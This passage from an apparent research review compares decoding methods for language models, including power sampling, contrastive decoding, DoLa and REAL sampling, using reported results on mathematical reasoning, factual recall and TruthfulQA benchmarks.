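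Training a model to minimise entropy similarly produces early gains and later losses. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps to be more certain of its own responses to a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.0% to 78.8%. With further training, entropy kept falling but the average score on four mathematics benchmarks declined, which they call overconfidence. The average score could differ by a factor of two between random seeds. Llama-3.1-8B barely improved, from 23.6% to 24.3% on average, and a model that had already had reinforcement learning fell from 44.1% to 39.1%. Gao and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised, but they chose a problem that the model solved only some of the time, which requires knowing the correct answer. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial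 gains for a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on strictly decontaminated data, so memorised test answers are unlikely to fully explain such gains.

### A comparison on the same models

Talwar and colleagues tested whether the gains from power sampling depend on the power distribution. They ran several methods on the same models, with an exponent of 4 or the matching temperature of 0.25, and turned off truncation because it would have changed the distribution.

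They also built Power-RLOO, which trains a small set of extra weights to make the model's output match the power distribution. This lets them judge the value of the power distribution separately from the flaws of the samplers, although Power-RLOO isn't a decoding method. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA |
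|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
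| Power-RLOO | failed | failed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, Power-SMC raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's accuracy by 31.6 points, and low temperature accounted for 24.1 of them. Best-of-N with resampling, which keeps the 4 most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens, gained 31.0 points, although it is not designed to sample from the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from finding text to which the model assigns high probability.

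But the scoring rule matters. Choosing the answer with the highest total log-probability did slightly worse than a single low-temperature sample, perhaps because total log-probability favours short answers. Choosing by average log-probability per token did better. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites less favourable best-of-N results from Ji and colleagues. On MATH500, the best of 32 answers scored 65.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 68.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both scores are about 6 points below power sampling, and the second is also slightly below low-temperature sampling. So only some versions of simple selection recover nearly all of the gain.

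The same methods had very little effect on GPQA. Power-SMC raised the base model's score from 28.6% to 31.9%, or about seven more correct answers out of 198. Best-of-N with resampling lowered the scores of the two tuned models by about 3 points each. A plausible reason is that GPQA depends more on specialist knowledge. If a model hasn't learned how a compound reacts, a more thorough search for likely text may find a more fluent justification of the wrong option.

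### Models that developers have already tuned

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same base model after training to follow instructions, gained only 3.8 points from Power-SMC on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. With plain sampling, it scored 73.1% on MATH500, higher than the base model with Power-SMC. Instruction training therefore seems to have already produced most of the improvement that sharpening could provide on this test.

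In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report even less benefit for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Power sampling raised its MATH500 accuracy from 49.2% to 49.4%, while a temperature of 0.25 lowered it to 41.2%. The same temperature lowered its GPQA accuracy from 33.3% to 30.3%.

Instruction tuning doesn't always remove the benefit of sharpening. Phi-3.5-mini is also instruction-tuned, and it gained 7.7 points on MATH500 in Talwar and colleagues' experiment and 51.9 on HumanEval in Karan and Du's. It started from low scores on both tests, so the benefit may depend on how often plain sampling misses a correct answer that the model could have given.

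None of these models is close to the current state of the art. It is unknown whether power sampling would help a recent model trained to reason at length, although the results for tuned models suggest a smaller gain than the headline figures do.

### A gain larger than calibration allows

Sharpening can't raise a calibrated model's accuracy by more than 25 points, so the 31.6-point gain is too large for a model that is calibrated over final answers. The score under plain sampling gives a tighter limit. For a calibrated model, that score is the average of $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is at least $p_{\max}^2$ on every question. With bars for averages over questions, it follows that

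$$\overline{p_{\max}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\,\overline{\textstyle\sum_i p_i^2}\,}$$

A calibrated model that gets 39.0% right by sampling can therefore get at most $\sqrt{0.390}$, or 62.4%, by always giving its most likely answer. The table applies this limit to the published scores. For HumanEval, programs that behave identically count as one answer.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Limit if calibrated | Power-SMC or power sampling |
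|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 (Talwar and colleagues) | 39.0% | 62.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 (Karan and Du) | 49.8% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 (Karan and Du) | 49.6% | 70.4% | 74.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval (Karan and Du) | 21.3% | 46.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 (Talwar and colleagues) | 73.1% | 85.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA (Talwar and colleagues) | 28.6% | 53.5% | 31.9% |

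Three of the scores exceed the limit. In those cases the model must have been underconfident, giving its best answers less probability than their accuracy warranted. We would expect this if stray tokens ruin many long solutions that would otherwise have been right. A base model that samples from its whole vocabulary can wander off the subject, fail to stop before the length limit (1,564 tokens for Talwar and colleagues), or never state a final answer in the required form. Sharpening would then help mainly by letting the model finish what it usually does correctly, rather than by correcting false beliefs.

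The excess for Qwen2.5-7B depends on which paper's baseline is right. Both papers report 70.6% after sharpening, but Karan and Du's plain-sampling score is 10.8 points higher. With that baseline, the gain is 20.8 points instead of 31.6, and the final score is exactly at the limit. The baselines probably differ because of the set-up, such as the prompt or the length limit. The pattern across models is therefore safer evidence of underconfidence than the 31.6-point gain alone.

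A model can score below the limit without being calibrated, because overconfidence would also keep the gain small. On GPQA, the base model scored more than 20 points below the most a calibrated model could reach.

### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

A higher exponent should move samples towards more probable text. Talwar and colleagues checked this on one MATH500 question with exponents of 1.5, 2 and 4. Power-SMC's answers fell in nearly the same narrow band of log-probability at all three exponents, whereas the log-probability of Power-RLOO's answers rose steadily. Talwar and colleagues also ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 revisions. As the exponent grew, the sampler behaved increasingly like a hill climber, accepting changes that made the text more probable and tending to reject others.

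One question is a small sample, but Karan and Du's results are consistent with the same explanation. In their experiments, accuracy on MATH500 stayed fairly stable for exponents of 2 and above.

When Talwar and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model to match the power distribution, it collapsed into very short answers, and they could not report a score. The power distribution can favor such answers because a guess without any working can be more probable than any particular worked solution.

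Suppose a model gives a guess without reasoning a probability of 0.1% and divides the rest equally among 500-token solutions whose tokens each have a probability of 0.98. Each solution then has a probability of about 0.004%, and there are roughly 24,000 of them. Raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and renormalizing makes the guess about 350,000 times as likely as any single solution. Its share of samples rises from 0.1% under plain sampling to 94%.

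Talwar and colleagues point out that the samplers avoid this collapse because they don't converge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct avoided it too, probably because instruction training gives a model a strong tendency toward answers of a certain length. On that model, Power-RLOO had the best score of any method on both tests, but on Phi it trailed Power-SMC on MATH500. Talwar and colleagues write that best-of-N beat even Power-RLOO on GPQA, but in their own results Power-RLOO scored higher, with 41.0% against 36.5% on the tuned Qwen model and 29.2% against 28.7% on Phi.

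Milder sharpening may be a better target. When Talwar and colleagues drew many answers, an exponent of 1.5 made at least one correct answer more likely than with the unsharpened model, while higher exponents made it less likely. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained models towards the power distribution and had more success. At the same temperature, single answers from the trained models were up to 23.0 points more accurate on MATH500 and 27.3 points more accurate on GSM8K than those from the untrained models. They also beat published results for power sampling with 64 candidates, by 2.4 and 3.5 points. The models learned an effective exponent of between 1.19 and 2.02, well below the usual 4.

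### Which questions to sharpen

Xiao and colleagues prove exactly when a little more sharpening helps. Let $P$ be the chance that a response drawn from the power distribution is correct, and let $\mu_C$ and $\mu_I$ be the average log-probabilities, under the original model, of the correct and incorrect responses it produces. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,(\mu_C - \mu_I)$$

Accuracy rises with the exponent if correct responses are more likely on average than incorrect ones, and falls if they are less likely. The effect is largest on questions that the model gets right about half the time, because of the factor $P(1-P)$.

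In the earlier example, the true answer has three wordings with a probability of 0.2 each and the false answer has a probability of 0.4, so $P$ is 0.6 and the difference in log-probability is −0.69. The formula gives −0.17, which means that accuracy initially falls at a rate of about 17 percentage points per unit increase in the exponent. The effect on accuracy can also reverse as the exponent rises. At very high exponents, accuracy depends only on the most probable correct response and the most probable incorrect one. Sharpening may therefore raise accuracy at first, by removing unlikely nonsensical answers, and then lower it as probability concentrates on one well-worded error.

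Xiao and colleagues tried exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 MATH500 problems. No exponent was best for every problem. An exponent of 2 came closest, with accuracy on average 13 points below that of the best exponent for each problem, compared with 17 points below for the usual exponent of 4. Some of both gaps must be noise, since the highest of five imprecise measurements tends to be too high.

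Adaptive Power Sampling adjusts the exponent for each question. It has no access to the correct answers, so it uses agreement among responses instead. It first draws four responses with an exponent of 4 and checks whether the answers that more responses give also have higher log-probability. If they do, it raises the exponent, and otherwise it lowers it, within a range of 1 to 8. It repeats this, drawing at most 12 responses in total, then takes a vote among those drawn at the final exponent.

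For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 81.4% on MATH500, 62.8% on HumanEval and 42.9% on GPQA, compared with 74.8%, 57.3% and 38.9% for ordinary power sampling. For DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, it raised MATH500 accuracy from 49.2% to 54.9%, while ordinary power sampling had produced almost no improvement.

The comparison isn't a fair test of adaptation, because the adaptive scores come from votes over as many as 12 responses, whereas the Qwen scores for ordinary power sampling come from single responses. The right baseline would have been a vote over 12 responses at a fixed exponent. The HumanEval results for different budgets give a rough idea of the effect of adaptation. The method scored 58.5% with four responses, when it couldn't adjust the exponent, and 62.8% with 12, but that increase combines the effects of adaptation and extra votes. The method also needs a lot of computation. If each response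 takes nine times as many tokens as an ordinary one, 12 take more than 100 times as many as a single ordinary response.

The adaptive method also did not always perform best. On GPQA, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 38.9% with it and 43.0% with low temperature alone, the simplest method in the comparison.

Sharpening before a vote can also do harm, as it did in all six tests that Yang and colleagues ran on PHYSICS and LiveAoPSBench, a set of competition problems. Adjusting the exponent may prevent some of this harm, but if a common wrong answer is also the most likely one, the adaptive method will raise the exponent and make the error more certain.

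### Which parts of a solution to sharpen

Guo and colleagues found that 57% of 192-token blocks in HumanEval solutions had low entropy throughout, meaning the model was nearly certain of every token. Revising these blocks would change almost nothing, so their version of the Metropolis–Hastings sampler skips them. In the other blocks, it starts revisions just before high-entropy tokens and considers five new versions at a time.

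The main benefit of revising only the latest block is speed. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this variant ran 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast as ordinary power sampling on MATH500 and 9.3 to 12.6 times as fast on HumanEval. Guo and colleagues ran both methods in the same software, so the comparison is fairer than one based on published timings.

The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker. In their main results, the method was best or tied for best among the untrained methods in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but for each combination they report its score at the best of four entropy thresholds. When they repeated the experiment with eight random seeds, thresholds up to 0.4 gave a statistically significant improvement over power sampling on MATH500 and about the same scores on HumanEval and GPQA. On Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary power sampling still scored higher on HumanEval and GPQA.

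Choosing positions by entropy mattered most on GPQA. With one threshold, accuracy was 38.4% when the method started revisions near high-entropy tokens and 33.3% when it picked positions at random. The difference is about ten questions from a single run, so it isn't strong evidence. Skipping too many positions can also lower accuracy, as it did consistently across seeds on MATH500 with the highest threshold, 0.8.

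Legrand and colleagues' results also support selective sharpening, but in the first few steps, where a model may be choosing its approach. The two ideas are compatible if early decisions tend to have high entropy. The case for either is less clear for factual text. Guo and colleagues note that high entropy in open-ended writing often reflects freedom of style. In a biography, the model may be as uncertain about an adjective as about a date of birth.

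### No direct test on factual recall

Nobody appears to have published a test of power sampling that counts false answers and abstentions on the factual question benchmarks SimpleQA, TriviaQA or PopQA. The experiments in this section therefore do not directly measure whether power sampling reduces hallucination in factual recall.

Wrong mathematical answers are a weak proxy for hallucination. An algebra slip, a solution cut off by the token limit and a confident fabrication all count as wrong on MATH500, so a higher score could mean that any of them became rarer.

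The temperature experiments are probably the best available guide to how power sampling affects very short factual answers. Power sampling is identical to low-temperature sampling when the whole response is one token, and the two should often be close when the response is a few tokens. Pan and colleagues found no significant change in complete recall between temperatures of 0 and 1, so a large benefit from power sampling on such questions would be surprising.

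Longer factual answers could behave differently, because the power distribution gives more weight to statements whose probability is concentrated in a few wordings. Abstentions could therefore become rarer or more common, depending on how many ways the model phrases them. A useful experiment would run plain sampling, low temperature, best-of-N and power sampling on the same SimpleQA questions with the same prompt, and count correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately.

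## Methods tested on both reasoning and factual recall

The power sampling results come mostly from mathematics, while the temperature results on recall come from other papers with different models, prompts and scoring. Researchers have tested several other decoding methods on both kinds of task with the same model, which makes it easier to tell whether the effect depends on the task. Most of these methods do more than sharpen the distribution. Unlike temperature and truncation, a method that reorders the candidate tokens can promote a correct token that the model ranks second, but it can also demote a correct token that the model ranks first.

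### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" model. It favours tokens that the expert rates much more highly than the amateur does. In the version tested by O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the new logit of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \begin{cases} (1+\beta)\,e_i - \beta\,a_i & \text{if } p_e(i) \ge \alpha \max_j p_e(j) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

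where $e_i$ and $a_i$ are the expert's and the amateur's logits, $p_e$ is the expert's probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the contrast. The condition is the same cut as min-p truncation, with a fraction $\alpha$ of 0.1. Each token that passes the cut gets a probability proportional to

$$p_e(i)\left(\frac{p_e(i)}{p_a(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

In the following invented example, $\beta$ is 0.5.

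| | Expert | Amateur | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Token B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Token C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

Token B overtakes A because the amateur model gives B a low probability, and the entropy hardly changes. If the amateur gave every token the same probability, the formula would reduce to sampling from the expert at a temperature of $1/(1+\beta)$, or 0.67. Contrastive decoding therefore mildly sharpens the distribution and reorders tokens, and the amount of each depends on the amateur.

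O'Brien and Lewis used LLaMA-65B as the expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the amateur. The table gives accuracy in percent. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, and TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions. OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice test that O'Brien and Lewis classed as factual recall.

| Test | Greedy | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with written-out reasoning | 51.0 | 56.8 |
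| StrategyQA, with written-out reasoning | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| MATH, with written-out reasoning | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Bare multiplications and subtractions | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| TriviaQA | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 60.0 | 57.8 |

The gain on GSM8K disappeared when O'Brien and Lewis removed the worked solutions from the prompt, so that the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Better arithmetic doesn't explain the gain, because in 100 GSM8K answers they checked by hand, contrastive decoding raised arithmetic errors from 4% to 8%. It slightly reduced misunderstandings and missing steps, and it also reduced copying from the question. These differences are small and come from a small sample, but they fit the idea that the method helps a model plan a solution more than it helps produce a particular number or name.

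O'Brien and Lewis found that TriviaQA's answer key was incomplete. They checked 100 answers marked wrong from each method, and 49 of the greedy answers and 46 of the contrastive answers were correct. Extrapolating from this gives scores of about 85.8% for greedy decoding and 83.7% for contrastive decoding. The gap is still about 2 points, but the small sample adds a standard error of about 2 points. On this evidence alone, the loss on TriviaQA could be due to chance.

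### Why an obvious answer can lose

In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect contrastive decoding to hurt factual recall. In their example of what they call "obvious blindness", a question's clues point to bees. A small model already knows this, so subtracting its logits penalises "bees". The small model gives the rarer word "invertebrates" almost no probability, so that word gets a large boost, although many invertebrates can't fly.

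Suppose the expert assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "bees" and 0.1 to "invertebrates", while the amateur assigns 0.4 and 0.001. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are 0.56 and 1.0, so the wrong answer, "invertebrates", has the higher weight. The cutoff doesn't remove it because 0.1 is more than a tenth of 0.5.

Chang and colleagues also prove that contrastive decoding is a form of extrapolation. If each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, the method gives the logits of a hypothetical larger model. For the formula above, the theorem implies a size of

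$$s_{\text{expert}}\left(\frac{s_{\text{expert}}}{s_{\text{amateur}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

With a 65-billion-parameter expert, a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur and $\beta = 0.5$, the extrapolation corresponds to a model with about 430 billion parameters. With $\beta = 1$ it corresponds to 2.8 trillion, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 44.6%, which suggests that the linear extrapolation doesn't hold at that size. A real 430-billion-parameter LLaMA would presumably have answered more trivia questions correctly than the 65-billion one, so the extrapolation seems to have failed on TriviaQA even at $\beta = 0.5$.

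The choice of amateur also affects reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis found that a 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered GSM8K accuracy, and *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect for LLaMA-65B, whose accuracy fell from 51.2% to 44.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model can do some of the reasoning itself, so subtracting its scores penalises sound steps as well as bad ones.

### Comparing a model with its own layers

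A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces the next-token probabilities. DoLa, the method of Chuang and colleagues, replaces the amateur model with an earlier layer of the same model:

1. Apply the model's output step to several earlier layers as well as the last, which gives a next-token distribution for each.
2. Choose the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final one.
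3. Discard tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability.
4. Score each remaining token by the logarithm of its final probability divided by its earlier probability, and turn the scores into probabilities.

DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge emerges in a model's later layers. When LLaMA names the capital of Washington State, the probability of "Seattle" stays similar throughout the layers, while that of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises towards the end. For example, if Seattle's probability stays at 0.5 while Olympia's rises from 0.05 to 0.4, the ratios of final to earlier probability are 1 and 8, so DoLa gives Olympia 89% of the probability the two share. But DoLa doesn't always lower entropy. If two tokens have final probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and both have doubled since the earlier layer, DoLa makes them equally likely.

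On four sizes of LLaMA, DoLa changed GSM8K accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.8 points and raised StrategyQA accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of answers judged both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points.

END, short for cross-layer entropy enhanced decoding, looks at each candidate token separately. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

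1. Take the candidate's probability at each of the later layers and rescale these values to add up to 1.
2. Calculate their entropy, $E$. It is low if the candidate's probability rose suddenly and high if it barely changed.
3. Multiply the candidate's final probability by $e^{-\lambda E}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and rescale.

In END, entropy ($E$) measures how evenly one token's probability is spread over layers, not the model's uncertainty about the next token. The method favours tokens that emerge in late layers, which can change how candidates rank. Suppose token A has probabilities 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 at four layers, and token B has 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.25. Then $E$ is 1.39 for A and 0.54 for B. B scores higher than A with $\lambda = 0.5$ (0.19 against 0.17), but not with $\lambda = 0.25$ (0.22 against 0.23). Both values of $\lambda$ are within the range that Wu and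 colleagues used for short factual questions.

END raised Llama-2-7B-chat's exact-match accuracy from 44.4% to 46.9% on TriviaQA and from 21.8% to 24.0% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Activation Decoding, a 2024 method that adjusts each candidate token's probability by how sharply the prompt's words activate it inside the model, reached 46.4% and 23.0% in the same tests. Both methods improved factual recall, but Wu and colleagues didn't test mathematics.

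*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) creates its amateur model by switching off the original model's "retrieval heads", the parts of the network that copy information from earlier text, and then contrasts the intact model with the damaged one. In the main version, the contrast strength $\beta$ equals the entropy of the intact model's next-token distribution, so the contrast is strongest where the model is least certain. This reorders candidate tokens but barely affects overall uncertainty. On multi-step questions with documents, average entropy was 0.29, compared with 0.30 for the baselines.

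Retrieval heads work on text in the prompt, so DeCoRe should help mainly when the prompt contains the answer, and it does. With Llama-3-8B and supporting documents, accuracy on MuSiQue's multi-step questions rose from 69.8% to 74.5%. Without documents, it fell slightly, from 14.6% to 13.9%, and accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed (56.6% to 56.4%). Gema and colleagues call the gains on recall marginal.

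CoCoA combines a search for likely text with a check on the layers. Where several next tokens are plausible, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, let the model continue from each of them for a short span $S$. They measure $D(S)$, the average disagreement between the model's internal representations of the span in its middle layers, and keep the span with the highest score:

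$$\log p(S)\,\big[1 + \alpha\, D(S)\big]$$

The logarithm is negative, so more disagreement lowers the score. With $\alpha = 0$, the method picks the most likely span, which is sharpening by search. This raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 66.0% to 76.3% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and adding the layer signal raised it to 80.0%. About three quarters of the improvement came from the search. The search also increased the share of answers in which the model declined from 13.5% to 23%.

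In reasoning tests, CoCoA raised GSM8K accuracy from 70.6% to 71.8%, or 16 more problems out of 1,319. With another model, it raised the share of programming tasks solved from 32% to 40%. Its other factual test, Natural Questions, supplied the relevant text, so it doesn't measure recall. On that test, exact matches rose from 48.3% to 51.2%, while the share of answers judged truthful fell from 89.8% to 89.0%.

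### Four methods on one model

Gema and colleagues ran DeCoRe and the three older methods on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their tests included PopQA, which asks about less well-known people and things, and MuSiQue. They gave the model no documents for MuSiQue, so it had to recall several facts and combine them in written-out steps.

| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | MuSiQue | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative |
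|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 74.8 | 40.6 | 20.2 | 66.5 |
| Contrastive decoding, 8B amateur | 72.8 | 37.0 | 17.2 | 76.4 |
| DoLa, early layers | 74.7 | 40.7 | 20.2 | 66.3 |
| Activation Decoding | 74.1 | 40.5 | 20.2 | 54.6 |
| DeCoRe, main version | 74.8 | 40.6 | 20.6 | 49.1 |

In the table, contrastive decoding again lowered TriviaQA accuracy by about 2 points, this time with a different model family and a different amateur. It lowered PopQA accuracy by more. These results make O'Brien and Lewis's finding of a small loss on recall more believable. Contrastive decoding also lowered the multi-step score, but this was not a fair test of the gains on reasoning, because the amateur had 8 billion parameters and large amateurs are known to harm reasoning.

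The three methods that use the model's own internals had almost no effect on recall. Wu and colleagues found gains from Activation Decoding on a small Llama 2 model, but here it led to small losses.

DoLa's large gains on TruthfulQA have also mostly failed to reappear in newer models. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on six models, and every score was within 1.6 points of greedy decoding. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tried seven layer settings with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 200 questions, and the best was 1 point below greedy. Sun had to rewrite DoLa because the official code doesn't support Llama 3, so a difference in implementation may partly explain the result. Subbalakshmi and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for their Llama 3 model and a loss of 10 for Qwen2.5-7B.

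There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. The original LLaMA models had no instruction training, so their errors may have been easier to correct. Chuang and colleagues also added a penalty on repeated words, so the right comparison would have been greedy decoding with the same penalty. But Wu and colleagues found that DoLa improved Llama-2-7B-chat, which is instruction-trained, by 10 points, so instruction training can't be the whole explanation.

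The newest models evaluated in these tests of layer-based and contrastive methods are Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. The methods' effect on the models in use at the end of 2026 is unknown. Most of the methods need access to the network's internals, so users of closed models can't try them.

### What TruthfulQA measures

In the table above, TruthfulQA scores range from 17 points below greedy decoding to 10 points above it, but three of the four methods barely changed the TriviaQA and PopQA scores. The fourth, contrastive decoding, raised the TruthfulQA score and lowered both recall scores. A gain on TruthfulQA is therefore poor evidence that a model recalls facts better.

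TruthfulQA's 817 questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, for example about how long to wait before reporting a missing person. A small model has probably learned these false answers, so contrastive decoding, which subtracts the small model's log-probabilities from a larger model's, should make them less likely. On ordinary trivia questions the popular answer is usually true, so the same subtraction penalizes correct answers. This would explain why contrastive decoding raises TruthfulQA scores and lowers trivia scores, although no study has tested the explanation directly.

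The combined score also doesn't show how often a model abstains. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a method can raise the score by making a model answer more often. Chuang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-33B show how much this matters (all figures in percent).

| | Greedy | DoLa | Contrastive decoding, 7B amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no comment" | 38.1 | 8.2 | 62.7 |
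| Judged false | 37.5 | 43.6 | 18.5 |
| Judged truthful and informative | 31.7 | 49.1 | 36.7 |

DoLa raised the combined score by 17 points, but it also raised the share of false answers by 6 points. For example, the model declined to name the effects of red shoes under greedy decoding, but with DoLa it claimed that they make it harder to hide. Contrastive decoding halved the false answers, but the model declined to comment on most questions. END had a similar effect to DoLa on Qwen2-7B. It raised the combined score from 41% to 62%, while the share of truthful answers fell from 73.6% to 70.8%. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on whether the goal is fewer hallucinations or more useful answers.

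Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA can rise while free answers get worse. The multiple-choice version compares the probabilities that the model gives to prepared answers, instead of having it write its own. On Llama-3-70B, DeCoRe raised the score for ranking the best answer first (MC1) from 49.6% to 54.0%, while the share of free answers that were truthful and informative fell from 66.5% to 49.1%. A method can also raise one multiple-choice score and lower another. MC2 measures the total probability given to the true answers, and on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one version of CoCoA raised MC1 by 6 points and lowered MC2 by 6. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that sharp score distributions suit MC1 and flat ones suit MC2. DoLa's original results don't fit this explanation neatly, since its gains were 13 to 23 points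 on MC2 but under 1 point on MC1 for three of the four models.

Researchers also tune most of these methods separately for each test. Chuang and colleagues contrasted the final layer with higher layers for TruthfulQA and with lower ones for reasoning. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 1 and 3 for free answers and between 0.25 and 0.5 for short factual questions. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, chose the layer with the lowest entropy for TruthfulQA and the one with the highest for everything else. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's MC1 score was 36.1% with the lowest-entropy layer and 30.2% with the highest. A user who doesn't know in advance which kind of question is coming can't switch rules, so the published scores probably overstate what one fixed setting would achieve.

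The scores also depend on which model grades the answers. Sun had three models grade the same greedy answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the share judged truthful and informative was 61% with Llama 3.3, 51% with a Qwen model and 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Differences of a few points between decoding methods are small compared with that 22-point range. In Sun's fairest comparison for plain sharpening, which used all 817 questions, a temperature of 0.3 scored 1.0 point above greedy decoding, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to +3.5. On TriviaQA the difference was 0.6 points. Asking the model to reason in writing had a much larger effect, raising TriviaQA accuracy from 75.6% to 81.2%.

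### Sharpening only where doubt is avoidable

A fixed top-p threshold treats all high entropy alike, whether it comes from having many valid next words, as at the start of a sentence, or from missing knowledge, as with the name of a film's screenwriter. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish the two by estimating how uncertain an infinitely large model would be.

They start with several models of different sizes, all trained on the same text. Entropy tends to fall as models grow, so they train a tiny model with 70 million parameters to predict the curve at each position and extend it to infinite size. If $H$ is the predicted entropy of the model in use and $H_\infty$ is the limit of the curve, the top-p threshold for the next token is

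$$p = e^{-(H - H_\infty)/T}$$

Here $T$ controls the overall strength and isn't the usual temperature setting. Suppose $T$ is 2, and $H$ is 3 for both the screenwriter's name and the start of a sentence. If $H_\infty$ is 0.5 for the name, the threshold is 0.29 and only the top few candidates remain. If $H_\infty$ is 2.8 for the start of the sentence, the threshold is 0.90 and most of the variety remains. REAL sampling can therefore remove candidates but not reorder them.

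In automatic checks against Wikipedia, REAL sampling with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model gave more factual continuations than top-p at the same level of variety. Human judges preferred REAL on factual accuracy in 26% of comparisons and top-p in 20.5%, with the rest tied, but this difference could be due to chance. They preferred a combination of REAL and contrastive decoding to top-p by a significant margin, 35.5% to 21.5%. The paper does not test mathematical reasoning.

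A theorem in the paper shows that REAL sampling can exclude every false token when $T = 1$, provided that the top tokens are true and the entropy estimate is perfect. These assumptions rule out the difficult case, in which the model ranks a wrong answer highest. Uncertainty that an infinitely large model could avoid may also be unavoidable for the model in use. For a birthday that the smaller model never learned, $H$ is high and $H_\infty$ may be near zero, so REAL would cut the candidates down to a few dates and output one of them. The estimate would correctly identify a gap in the model's knowledge, but REAL has no way to use it to make the model answer "I don't know".

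### Voting on calculations and facts

Self-consistency, which returns the most frequent of several sampled answers, also gives results that vary greatly by task. O'Brien and Lewis compared one greedy answer from LLaMA-65B with a vote over 20 sampled answers. The first four tests in the table are sets of word problems.

| Test | One greedy answer | Vote over 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.0 | 68.0 |
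| SVAMP | 69.1 | 77.3 |
| ASDiv | 67.2 | 73.6 |
| AQuA | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| StrategyQA | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.0 |

Voting raised accuracy by 17 points on GSM8K but not at all on CommonsenseQA, whose everyday questions often need little step-by-step reasoning. It also added 10 points on StrategyQA, which shows that voting can help with facts when the model has to combine them. When O'Brien and Lewis added contrastive decoding to the vote, GSM8K accuracy rose further, to 74.0%. Removing unlikely tokens without reordering the rest gave no benefit with many samples, so the extra gain came from the reordering.

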